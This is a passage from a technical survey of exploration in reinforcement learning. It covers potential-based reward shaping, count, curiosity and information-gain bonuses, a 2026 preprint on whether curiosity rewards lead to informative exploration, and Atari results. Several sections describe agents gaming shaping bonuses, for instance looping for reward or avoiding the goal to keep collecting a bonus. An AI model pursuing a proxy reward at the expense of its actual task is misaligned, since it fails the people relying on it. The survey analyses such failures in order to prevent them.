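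Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a row of four positions. Reaching the goal at the end gives a reward of 100, and every other move gives −1. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. The agent then gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and without discounting it can collect more than 100 by repeating these steps instead of reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the two steps total −2, as they did without the bonus.

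### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to speed up learning is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned the repair for the bicycle into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Potential works like height. The agent earns a bonus for climbing and pays it back on the way down, so without discounting a round trip earns exactly nothing.

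To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the discounted bonuses over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, this equals −Φ(s₀). That amount depends only on the starting state, so the bonus changes the return of every policy from that state equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. The same result holds in a task that never ends if the potential is bounded, because γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows.

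A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best still falls exactly 0.05 short after the bonus is added, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975.

Ng and colleagues also prove that the potential-based form is necessary, but in a limited sense. Any bonus of another form can make a worse policy look best in some environment, though not necessarily in every one. For example, a small enough bonus for watching static leaves Door A the best choice. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that every non-trivial environment has harmless bonuses that are not potential-based. But to make an ordinary bonus small enough, the designer has to know the size of the prize and how long the agent can watch, which she doesn't need to know if she uses a potential.

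### A potential in the corridor

Suppose the designer sets Φ to 0 in the hall, 0.1 in the first room of the corridor, 0.2 in the second and so on up to 1 in the tenth. Φ is also 0 behind the other doors and at the end of an attempt. Without discounting, the agent receives a bonus of 0.1 for each corridor room it enters. If it makes a mistake in the sixth room, it loses the 0.6 it has collected. If it reaches the prize, it loses the 1 it has collected but keeps the prize.

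Every attempt therefore has the same total as under the task reward alone. This would still be true if the prize turned out to be worth only 0.3. The mild hatch, with its mean of 0.5, would then be the best choice with or without the potential. An ordinary bonus of 0.1 per room, with no repayment, would raise the corridor's total to 1.3 and make the corridor look better than the hatch.

The potential also makes the corridor much easier to learn, because the agent can learn before it reaches the prize. Each right choice before the last room earns 0.1 immediately, and each wrong choice takes away everything the agent has collected in that attempt. A greedy agent that keeps opening Door A reaches the prize within eleven attempts.

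Now suppose that the designer guesses wrong and makes Φ fall by 0.1 with each room. A right choice in the first room gives a bonus of −0.1, while a wrong one gives +0.1, which cancels the −0.1 the agent received on entering. Every attempt still has the same total as under the task reward, so the best policy is unchanged, as the theorem guarantees. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy, and a greedy agent will almost certainly learn to choose wrong in the first room and never see the prize.

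Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, credit Grześ with extending the original result to attempts that can end in different states. If the designer forgot to set the potential to zero at the end of each attempt, an agent that failed in the ninth room could keep a bonus of 0.9. It would then have a reason to end its attempts in places with a high potential, even if they offered no task reward.

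### A potential as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that giving a Q-learning agent a bonus based on a potential Φ has the same effect on learning as changing its initial estimates. If one agent receives the bonus and another instead starts with every estimate in state s higher by Φ(s), both make exactly the same changes to their estimates given the same experience. When the first agent corrects an estimate, the bonus adds γΦ(s′) and subtracts Φ(s). The second agent's estimate for the next state already includes Φ(s′), and the estimate it is correcting includes Φ(s), so the correction is the same.

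The two agents' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. If the agents choose actions by comparing these estimates, as greedy and ε-greedy agents do, they behave identically. For an agent that keeps its estimates in a table, a potential is therefore a first guess at the value of each state, which the agent then corrects from experience.

The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that even this potential does not guarantee fast learning. It gives the best action in every state a shaped value of exactly zero, so an agent whose estimates also start at zero cannot tell the best action, once tried, from one it has never tried. If the estimates start slightly below zero, the best action stands out as soon as the agent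 tries it.

A designer usually has to base her guess on knowledge of the task. In Ng and colleagues' experiments, which Klassen describes, an agent had to cross a grid to the opposite corner, and the potential was an estimate of how many steps remained. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. Shaping helped agents learn faster, but the designers already knew where the goal was and the order of the flags.

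One kind of potential needs much less knowledge. If Φ is 1 in the hall and in every room, and 0 at the end of an attempt, the agent gets −1 for a wrong choice and 0 for a right one. A greedy agent again needs at most eleven attempts once it settles on Door A, even though no room has a higher potential than another. This is the same as starting with optimistic estimates, by Wiewiora's equivalence. He notes that in deterministic environments, an agent with optimistic estimates can find the goal in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, whereas one with low estimates can take exponential time.

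This is again optimism in the face of uncertainty, which makes watching new static look as promising to the agent as walking down the corridor. A potential can direct the agent towards one untried place over another only if the designer has some idea which is better.

The equivalence does not cover every agent. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a proof that certain forms of shaping speed up agents that learn a model of their environment. Wiewiora also thought potentials might be useful in continuous environments, where the designer cannot fill in a table of starting values.

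*BAMDP Shaping* compares a harmless potential with a useful one on Mountain Car, the problem of the weak car in a valley. When the agent received a bonus for distance from the lowest point, it eventually avoided the goal to keep collecting the bonus. Using the same distance as a potential prevented this but did not help the agent learn, possibly because the car lost its bonus whenever it rolled downhill to gain speed. When the potential was instead the greatest distance the car had reached so far, smoothed over time, the agent explored further and reached the goal sooner, without learning to avoid it. To choose this potential, the designers had to know that reaching a new height was progress and that rolling back was not a setback.

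### Why novelty bonuses can shift the goal

Count and curiosity bonuses generally lack the potential-based form. The agent gains a bonus for reaching a novel state and loses nothing when it leaves, so its total bonus depends on the path it takes. A detour through unfamiliar rooms can then yield more total reward than a direct walk to the prize.

This effect is temporary if the agent counts its visits over all of training and the number of states is limited. A bonus can reward the same detour forever if it is based on counts that reset each episode, or if it is based on prediction error and the detour leads to random static.

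*BAMDP Shaping* defines the potential over the agent's entire history, because a bonus that depends on the agent's past can't be written as a potential of the current state alone. For example, the designer could set the potential Φ to a tenth of the number of corridor rooms the agent has ever reached. Ignoring discounting, the agent then earns 0.1 the first time it reaches a room and nothing on later visits. The agent keeps this bonus because it never loses what it has learned.

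The paper proves that if such a potential never falls and has an upper limit, the bonus eventually has a negligible effect on the goal. The agent can gain from the bonus only by raising the potential, and the limit prevents it from rising substantially forever. In a test with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, the potential was the number of different levers tried. The agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the one that gave a reward. When the bonus instead rewarded variety in the last ten pulls, the agent kept leaving that lever.

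The guarantee sets no deadline for the bonus to lose its effect. A screen of a hundred black-and-white pixels can show about 10^30 patterns. A potential that counts the patterns seen has an upper limit, so the theorem applies, but the agent could watch new static for longer than anyone could run the program. *BAMDP Shaping* suggests instead measuring how accurately the agent's model predicts a fixed set of events. Watching static cannot raise that accuracy indefinitely, but the designer has to choose events that represent what the agent should learn.

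### Taking the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues' 2024 method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, converts an existing bonus into a potential-based one, so the designer doesn't have to supply a potential. The agent receives the bonus until the last step of an attempt, when the program subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting. Without discounting, an agent that earns a bonus of 2 by watching static loses 2 at the end.

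At any point in the attempt, the program will eventually take back both the bonus the agent has already received, which is fixed, and any bonus it earns from then on. The agent's next action therefore cannot change the total bonus still to come, so the best policy stays the same. The proof assumes that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later. This assumption holds for counts, prediction error and random network distillation, but not for most forms of empowerment.

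A large deduction at the end can teach the agent that the last places it reaches are bad, although these are often the ones it most needs to explore. A normalised version of the method subtracts the average bonus at every step, so the final deduction averages zero.

The researchers tested both versions on a small grid in which the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus for a square was α divided by the number of visits to it during the attempt. The table gives how many million training steps each agent needed to settle on a policy, and the average length of its attempts afterwards. The discount factor was 0.99 in the first column and 0.995 in the other two.

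| Reward | α = 0.005 | α = 0.02 | α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus taken back, normalised | 1.67; 36.4 | 1.67; 51.8 | 1.26; 51.2 |
| Bonus taken back, not normalised | 2.29; 37.1 | never settled | never settled |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46; 37.3 | 2.88; 60.5 | 6.07; 62.0 |
| No bonus | 2.95; 35.9 | never settled | never settled |

With the two larger bonuses, the normalised method was faster than the ordinary bonus and led to shorter routes. With the smallest bonus, it was slightly slower. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in an easy environment, the agent may learn that the bonus is worthless before it learns the task.

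An agent that correctly estimated its returns would have no reason to pursue the bonus, because the bonus could not raise them. The bonus therefore encourages exploration only while the agent's estimates are wrong. *BAMDP Shaping* also objects to taking back the whole bonus at the end of an attempt, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) generalises the method so that the program takes back each bonus after a chosen delay. With no delay, the bonus has no effect, and with a long enough delay, the program takes back all the bonuses at the end. Some of the delays tested worked better than both the original method and the ordinary bonus.

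But in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where attempts are long and rewards are rare, Forbes and colleagues (2025) found that neither of these methods beat random network distillation on its own. They proposed a method that adjusts the bonus only when it would change which actions are best for the task. The method lowers the bonus when a worse action would otherwise look best, and raises it when a best action would otherwise look worse. The agent can still collect a bonus that depends on its actions, and in this game it did better than with the ordinary bonus. The ideal version uses the true values of actions, but a real agent has only estimates. These are likely to be least reliable before the agent has found any task reward, which is when it most needs to explore.

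### Constraining the bonus or letting it fade

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) leaves the bonus unchanged and constrains the policy. The agent should maximise task reward plus bonus, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best policy. Since nobody knows that amount, the researchers turn the constraint into an adjustable weight, which reduces the influence of the bonus when exploration is unnecessary and increases it when the agent needs to explore.

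If the method could enforce the condition exactly, the final policy would do the task as well as possible. In practice, the agent relies on an estimate of the best task return, and Forbes and colleagues note that the method does not guarantee that the best policy will stay the same. An agent that has never reached the prize may have only a return of zero for comparison, and watching static meets that standard. The comparison becomes more useful once the agent knows a policy that earns some task reward.

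A simpler remedy is to reduce the bonus to zero on a schedule. Behboudian and colleagues proposed such a method in 2022, after showing that an earlier method for converting any reward into a potential could change the best policy. They multiply the expected return from the bonus by a weight that starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each attempt. Once the weight reaches zero, the agent learns from the task reward alone, so the bonus can no longer affect which policy is best.

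The designer has to decide how quickly the weight should fall. If it reaches zero after a thousand attempts and the agent has not yet found the prize, the agent has neither a bonus nor a task reward to learn from. If the agent finds the prize early, the bonus may keep distracting it for hundreds of attempts. The agent also needs enough time at the end to unlearn any habits it formed while pursuing the bonus. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, this method also failed to beat random network distillation.

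Even a bonus that preserves the goal in theory may not do so in a large program. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that the classical guarantee applies to a potential that does not change, whereas novelty and predictions change throughout training. How quickly a bonus can change before learning becomes unstable is still an open question. Many agents also learn from stored experience. If the program calculates the bonuses for two neighbouring steps with different versions of the potential, the terms may no longer cancel.

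### Separating the explorer from the exploiter

A designer can avoid the conflict by using one policy to explore and another to perform the task. The explorer can pursue a bonus of any form, because the exploiter learns from the explorer's experience but is scored only on the task reward. Jin and colleagues' reward-free agent already separated the two jobs by exploring before it was given a task.

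Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the best way found to reach each one. It picks a situation from the archive, returns to it, explores from there and saves anything new. The original version could return by restoring a saved game state. A second phase trains a policy to repeat the most successful routes reliably despite random disturbances. In the corridor, an agent that had reached the sixth room could start its next search there, without finding the first five right choices again.

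Never Give Up, by Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2020), trains a family of policies simultaneously with one neural network. It weights the novelty bonus differently for each policy, from zero upwards. All the policies contribute experience, and the one with zero weight learns to maximise the task reward alone. The designer therefore does not need to find a single value of β that suits both exploring and performing the task.

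These methods leave the goal unchanged, but they do not make the exploration useful. Go-Explore treats similar images as the same situation, so the designer's measure of similarity determines what enters the archive, and a poor measure could fill it with images of static. Restoring a saved state is easy in a video game but usually impossible for a robot, which has to find its own way back. The explorer also acts in the same environment as the exploiter, so if the explorer fails at the severe hatch, both are lost.

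The exploiter can learn only from the data the explorer collects. If the explorer spends 990 of 1,000 attempts watching static, the exploiter has only ten attempts to learn the corridor from. It will correctly ignore the static, but the prize may never appear in its data.

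## Whether maximising a curiosity reward yields informative exploration

If an exploiter can learn only from the explorer's data, the designer needs to know what data a curiosity reward will lead the explorer to collect. Experiments rarely settle this, because an agent that explores badly may have a bad reward or may not have learned to maximise it. In the October 2026 preprint *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett leave out training and ask what an agent would find out if it maximised its curiosity reward perfectly.

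### Comparing what two agents have found out

Judging the rewards requires a standard of good exploration other than the rewards themselves. One such standard is based on imitation. Suppose an agent has followed policy A, and a forger uses the agent's record to fake the record that policy B would have produced. The forger doesn't know which of the possible worlds the agent is in and must use the same method in all of them, but can make random choices and wait for A's record to grow. If the forgery can be made arbitrarily accurate, A counts as exploring at least as well as B.

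Suppose the three-door example has no hatch, and the possible worlds differ only in which choices are right in the corridor. An agent that has learned the corridor can forge a record of watching static by tossing coins, but an agent that has only watched static cannot forge a record of the first room, because it can only guess which choice is right. The corridor agent has therefore explored strictly better, however varied the static was.

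The error of a forgery is

δ = min over forging methods of (max over worlds of the distance between forged and real records),

where the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. A perfect forgery has an error of 0. A coin toss in place of a definite yes or no has an error of 1/2. Policy A explores at least as well as B if, for every n, the error in forging B's first n steps goes to zero as A's record gets longer.

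The idea comes from statistics, where David Blackwell and Lucien Le Cam compared experiments in this way in the 1950s and 1960s. If somebody has to make a decision with a payoff between 0 and 1, using a forgery with an error of 0.01 instead of the real record lowers the best expected payoff by at most 0.01. An agent that explores better by this standard is therefore at least as well prepared for any later decision.

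### The alarm

The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the agent switches the machine on, it must choose permanently between inspecting and playing. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. If it plays, the display stays on, but the agent is not told whether the alarm will ring. The display shows a digit determined by which button the agent presses and a colour determined by a fair coin. The agent knows these rules and can hear the alarm in both modes.

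An agent that inspected can simulate a player's record by copying the times the alarm rang and tossing coins for the colours, but a player cannot simulate the inspector's first observation, which shows whether the alarm will ever ring. However long the alarm has been silent, the player's record so far is the same whether it rings later or never. If the player guesses "it will ring" with probability x, the guess is wrong with probability 1 − x if the alarm will ring and x if it never will, so the larger of these two probabilities is at least 1/2.

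Viteri and colleagues show that several well-known rewards nevertheless make playing the best policy:

- With a pseudo-count bonus, the agent earns more when its observations are spread over several labels. An inspector sees the same blank observation at nearly every step, so it can earn only about 200 in 10,000 steps. A player that always presses the button with the less common digit earns about 337. For any run of at least 64 steps, every optimal policy plays.
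- With a bonus for surprisal, the player earns 1 bit for the colour each time it looks at the display, although it already knows that the colour is a coin toss. The inspector earns nothing from a blank display. This holds for every discount factor below 1, so making the agent more patient does not help.
- With empowerment, the player earns 1 bit whenever the display is on, because its button determines the digit. The inspector has no control over anything.

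The result is least damaging for empowerment, which was meant to measure control, because the player does have more control. For the other two, the example shows a problem that doesn't depend on poor learning. An agent watching a noisy television may be a poor learner that will eventually give up, but these agents know everything about the display from the start and still have no reason to leave it.

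By its own prior, the player in the example misses very little. The prior gives the alarm an even chance of never ringing and makes each successive delay half as likely as the one before, so after ten silent checks the player puts the chance of a later alarm at about one in a thousand. It fails only because the standard is defined by the worst possible world. But if inspection instead revealed a hidden coin that the agent could never see in any other way, the same three rewards would still make it play, and it would learn nothing about the coin.

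Other rewards fail in similar small examples. One reward encourages an agent to spread its time evenly over states. In one example, the agent can either run a test, which sends it to one of two states depending on an unknown bit, or move to one of those states at random. The random move spreads its visits more evenly, so every optimal policy chooses it and never learns the bit.

The paper's result for compression progress, Schmidhuber's version of learning progress, is weaker. Compression progress rewards the agent when an update to its model shortens the description of its past observations. In the example, one button reveals an unknown bit and another produces a random bit. A compressor that isn't given the wiring can't distinguish the resulting records. So for one of the two possible wirings, at least one optimal policy presses the random button. Other optimal policies may press the informative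 button, and the paper leaves open what happens if the compressor is given the set of possible worlds.

### Three bits in stages or four at once

A reward based on the agent's beliefs about the world, which therefore ignores known randomness, can still lead the agent to learn less than it could. Suppose the agent is in one of sixteen equally likely worlds, each described by four bits, and can choose only once between two actions. The first action reveals all four bits immediately. The second reveals three of them, one per step, and never reveals the fourth.

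Viteri and colleagues compare information gain with three other rewards for changes in belief. Brier gain adds up the squared changes in the probabilities of the worlds, the absolute reward adds up the sizes of those changes, and the Hellinger reward adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities. The table shows the expected total of each reward without discounting.

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
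|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

An agent with either of the last two rewards chooses the three bits. The absolute reward for a single update can never exceed 2, however much the agent learns from it, but each halving of the possibilities earns 1, so three halvings earn 3. The agent is rewarded for the total distance its beliefs move, which can be greater over several updates than in a single update that reaches the same beliefs.

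Information gain and Brier gain avoid this because their expected totals depend only on the initial and final beliefs. The intermediate terms cancel, much as in potential-based shaping.

The Hellinger and absolute rewards sometimes do better. At the alarm, both make inspection the best choice even without discounting, whereas the undiscounted totals of information gain and Brier gain do not distinguish between the two modes.

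### When information gain is enough

The main positive theorem covers information gain, Brier gain and a family of similar scores. If there are finitely many possible worlds, each with positive prior probability, and the agent maximises its undiscounted total reward, then any strict improvement in exploration strictly increases that total. If some policy can learn everything that any other policy could, the policies with the highest total are exactly those that do.

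The agent's expected reward is an average over worlds, so the proof has to get from average errors to worst-case errors. If the least likely world has a prior probability of 1/100, a forgery with an average error of 0.001 can have an error of at most 0.1 in any one world. As the average error goes to zero, so does the worst-case error.

This step fails in the alarm case, where there are infinitely many possible delays and no smallest probability. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and eventually gains both bits on average in either mode, so the undiscounted totals are equal. The theorem still holds for some other infinite sets of worlds.

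With any discount factor below 1, the inspector gets a higher return because it learns sooner. But discounting can also make an agent learn less, even when there are only four worlds. If one action reveals a single bit now and another reveals both that bit and a second one after ten steps, a discount factor of 0.9 makes the two late bits worth about 0.7 together, so the agent takes the single bit now and never learns the second.

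These results partly support the view that curiosity can be defined in general. Information gain is a single formula, and under the theorem's conditions it never gives a higher reward to the worse of two comparable ways of exploring. But the designer has to supply the set of possible worlds, and that choice determines whether an observation counts as evidence or noise. For example, if the alarm's colours were modelled as flips of a coin of unknown bias, playing would teach the agent something that inspecting did not, and neither mode would be strictly better.

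### Earlier knowledge-seeking agents

Laurent Orseau and colleagues had already designed agents whose only goal is to learn about their environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that such agents do not have to balance exploration against exploitation. Orseau made the stronger claim that exploration is exploitation for a knowledge-seeker in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*.

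Orseau's 2011 agent sought observations with high entropy. This works in a deterministic environment, where an agent can be surprised only because it does not know which environment it is in. Orseau acknowledged that in a random environment, the agent might watch static on a television forever.

To fix this, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) reward the agent for information gain instead. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, they prove that this agent does not treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

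That last property resembles the imitation standard but is weaker in one respect. As Viteri and colleagues explain, it concerns what could still happen from the agent's present position. An agent that has taken the three bits can correctly predict the result of everything it might do next, because nothing it can do will reveal the fourth bit, but it cannot say what the other action would have shown at the start. Under the imitation standard, this lost opportunity counts against the agent. The Hellinger and absolute rewards, which lead an agent to miss that opportunity, come from the same 2013 paper.

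### When no policy can learn everything

Suppose there are two unknown bits, and the agent can look at only one of them before it stops learning. If it looks at the first bit with probability s, its error in simulating what a look at the first bit would show is (1 − s)/2, and its error for the second is s/2. Any change that reduces one error increases the other, so no policy is strictly better than any other, and the standard doesn't help the designer choose between them.

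Viteri and colleagues construct a score that chooses between policies. They list enough possible experiments to represent all the others, give each a positive weight, and subtract the weighted forging errors from 1. Every strict improvement raises this score, even with infinitely many worlds. But when policies are not comparable, their ranking depends on the weights. If the first bit is the right turn in the corridor and the second is the colour of the wall, the designer should put nearly all the weight on the first, which requires knowing which exploration is good.

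No general procedure can calculate such a score for every policy. For example, an agent facing a machine with one unknown bit might run a computer program and reveal the bit only if the program finishes. The agent eventually learns as much as one that looked immediately if the program finishes, and nothing if it doesn't. A procedure that could calculate the score accurately for every policy could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved to be impossible in general. For the same reason, no general procedure can calculate undiscounted information gain exactly. It may still be possible to find a good policy in a restricted problem, and in this example the best policy is to look at once.

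### A small planning study and a failed benchmark

It is much less clear whether the new score is useful in practice. The researchers tested finite versions of it on 22 sets of four or eight small worlds. They gave the planner the exact rules of every possible world, so no agent had to learn from experience. They compared policies on the hardest of 32,768 four-step records to forge. With three steps to explore, the policy with the lowest average forging error did better than the Brier policy in 18 sets, tied in two and lost in two.

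They also chose six three-step records in each set and counted the sets in which a method could forge all six with an error of at most 0.02.

| Method | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Pseudo-count | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Brier gain | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Lowest average forging error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Lowest maximum forging error | 1 | 4 | 16 |

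Both tests measure forging, which the last two methods directly optimise, so those methods could be expected to have some advantage. An earlier benchmark measured how well the collected evidence would help someone guess yes-or-no facts about the world. In ten comparisons with Brier gain on that benchmark, a version of the new score won none, tied five and lost five, which fell short of the pass mark the researchers had set in advance. They report this result and also disclose that they designed parts of the later study after looking at its cases.

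The study also suggests that strict improvements may be rare. Of 88 pairs of policies compared directly, 84 were incomparable and the other four were equivalent within numerical tolerance, so the theorem about strict improvements applies to none of them.

The theoretical results are easier to trust than the planning study, even in a preprint. The calculations for the alarm and the four bits are short enough for a reader to repeat. AI systems helped with the whole project, including the proofs, and wrote versions of the proofs for the proof-checking program Lean. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that a formula in the paper matches the reward other researchers use.

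The results also assume a perfect optimiser that gets one chance at an irreversible choice. An agent that trains by restarting the machine many times would probably inspect it now and then before settling on play, so its stored experience would contain the answer. The examples therefore show that these rewards can favour uninformative behaviour, but not how much this harms ordinary training.

### Informative but useless

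An agent that gathers as much information as possible may still not gather the information it needs. Suppose Door B leads to a telephone directory instead of static. The agent can read one page per attempt, and each page lists a hundred unpredictable ten-digit numbers, or about 3,300 bits. The whole corridor contains 10 bits. An agent that maximises information gain over a thousand attempts will read a thousand pages, if the directory is that long, and never open Door A. Unlike an agent watching static, it really does learn something, but none of it helps the agent reach the prize.

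Under the imitation standard, an agent that reads the directory instead of exploring the corridor has not made a mistake. Neither it nor an agent that explored the corridor can imitate what the other has learned, so the standard does not rank one above the other. With unlimited time, an agent could learn both and would then be ready for any task. Jin and colleagues' reward-free agent has a similar aim, and they showed that preparing for every task can take far more experience than preparing for one. If that much experience is impractical, the designer has to exclude the directory from what counts as worth learning. She may be able to do this without knowing the way through the corridor, but she still needs some knowledge of the task.

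The severe hatch is a worse case. Suppose the agent knows that failure there is final but not how likely it is. An agent that plans ahead to maximise information will learn the corridor first. After that, only the odds of failure at the hatch are left to learn. Each try gives some information about them, so the agent will keep going through until it fails. By the imitation standard, it has explored strictly better than an agent that stayed away, even though it has lost every later prize.

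*curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more general result of this kind. In an environment that is even minimally difficult and dangerous, an agent that explores enough to guarantee strong performance in the long run will also get itself killed. The post recommends having a person or some other trusted party explore instead, which assumes that this party can tell which actions are safe.

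## Whether one bonus works across tasks: games and language models

An agent that maximises a curiosity reward can learn things that are useless for its task, but how often this happens depends on the task. If new experiences are usually useful, one bonus should help with many tasks, including some its designer didn't anticipate. Researchers have tested this mostly on old video games and more recently on language models.

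### Montezuma's Revenge

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must get through a maze of rooms full of traps, picking up keys and opening doors. The first level has 24 rooms, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. Burda and colleagues note that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

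Bellemare and colleagues gave their pseudo-count bonus to an agent that learned the values of actions with a neural network. They tested it on five games, which they chose because random actions explore them badly. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent could regularly find its way through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points by 100 million frames. Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero. The bonus also led to fast progress in *Venture*.

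Two years later, Burda and colleagues tested random network distillation on six hard games. They trained each agent for about 1.97 billion frames, or more than a year of continuous play at normal speed. The table shows the same learner's average final scores with no bonus, with a prediction-error bonus and with random network distillation.

| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | Random network distillation | Average human |
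|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

Random network distillation helped a lot in the first three games and little or not at all in the others. In *Pitfall!*, no agent found any positive reward.

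When the researchers removed the task reward from *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent still found more than half of the rooms, and in one run it found 21. This is good evidence that novelty alone can lead an agent deep into a game. But people design games so that players who make progress see new places, and novelty and progress probably go together less often in a factory.

The bonus also helped too little on a puzzle that requires planning. The level has six doors and four keys, and each key opens any one door and is then used up. The last two doors block the way to the end, so the player has to leave two easier doors closed. The agent earned points immediately for opening the easy doors and too little bonus for saving its keys, so it rarely solved the puzzle.

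Both groups of researchers changed more than the bonus. Bellemare and colleagues also altered how their agent estimated values, which improved its results with and without the bonus. Burda and colleagues estimated the value of the bonus separately from the value of the task reward, and used a different discount factor for each. Raising the discount factor for the task reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the agent's score, while the same change for the bonus lowered it. Running more copies of the game in parallel also helped.

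### One learner on sixty games

*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the bonuses themselves contributed by keeping the learner fixed and changing only the exploration method. The learner was Rainbow, a form of Q-learning that combines several later improvements. The paper compared four bonuses with ε-greedy exploration, in which ε was lowered to 1 per cent after an early phase. It also included noisy networks, which add random noise to the network's weights instead of using a bonus.

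The researchers tested each method on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames. One time in four, the game repeated the agent's previous action, so the agent could not just memorise a route. As was usual in the field, they first tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The table gives average scores for some of the games. Its pseudo-counts come from the older and simpler of two density models.

| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | Random network distillation | Noisy networks |
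|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
| *Venture* | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,646 |
| *Private Eye* | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| *Seaquest* | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,821 | 20,898 |
| *Chopper Command* | 12,578 | 12,133 | 2,675 | 9,556 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, both bonuses raised the score more than sixfold, and the newer one did barely better than the older. ε-greedy and the bonuses showed no visible difference in five of the other six games that researchers had classed as hardest to explore. In the sixth, *Gravitar*, ε-greedy was clearly better.

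Random network distillation had a higher average score than ε-greedy in 25 of the 60 games, and pseudo-counts did in 18. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Noisy networks scored higher than ε-greedy in 44 games, although they did worse than most of the bonuses in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

On *Venture*, the benefit of a bonus depends heavily on the learner. Burda and colleagues' agent scored 0 without a bonus and 1,859 with one, whereas Rainbow scored about 1,600 without one, exploring only through occasional random actions. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already do part of what a bonus does. It stores its experience and replays surprising events more often, so it can learn from a rare success without having to repeat it.

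The researchers also checked whether tuning on *Montezuma's Revenge* had made the bonuses too strong for ordinary games. They retuned two of the bonuses on five easier games, which improved scores in those five but not in other easy games. They also extended training to a billion frames in the hard games and a few easy ones. Scores in most of the hard games stopped rising, and only random network distillation in *Montezuma's Revenge* benefited from the extra training.

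This comparison shows that adding the random network distillation bonus to a good learner does not generally improve it, and that success in one famous game had made these bonuses look more widely useful than they were. It doesn't show how well the best complete system can do, because it left out the separate value estimates and other changes that the method's inventors had made to the learner.

### What Agent57 and Go-Explore reached

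Two later systems scored much higher in these games, but both added more than a bonus. Taïga and colleagues cite a score of 400,000 in *Montezuma's Revenge* for Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of situations and returns to them. The original version of Go-Explore could restore saved game states and Rainbow could not, so their scores are not directly comparable.

Agent57, which Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues introduced in 2020, was the first agent to beat the standard human score in all 57 games of a common Atari benchmark. It builds on Never Give Up, which trains several policies that each give the novelty bonus a different weight. Agent57 adds a controller that tries these policies during training and learns which one currently earns the most task reward. The controller can then choose a policy with a large bonus in games where novelty helps and one with almost no bonus in other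 games.

This is the best evidence from games that a single recipe can work across tasks. The designers did not have to know which games need exploration, but the agent had to learn this in each game from the task reward, using far more experience than Rainbow had. The controller has nothing to compare until the agent scores its first point.

### The same bonus with different task rewards

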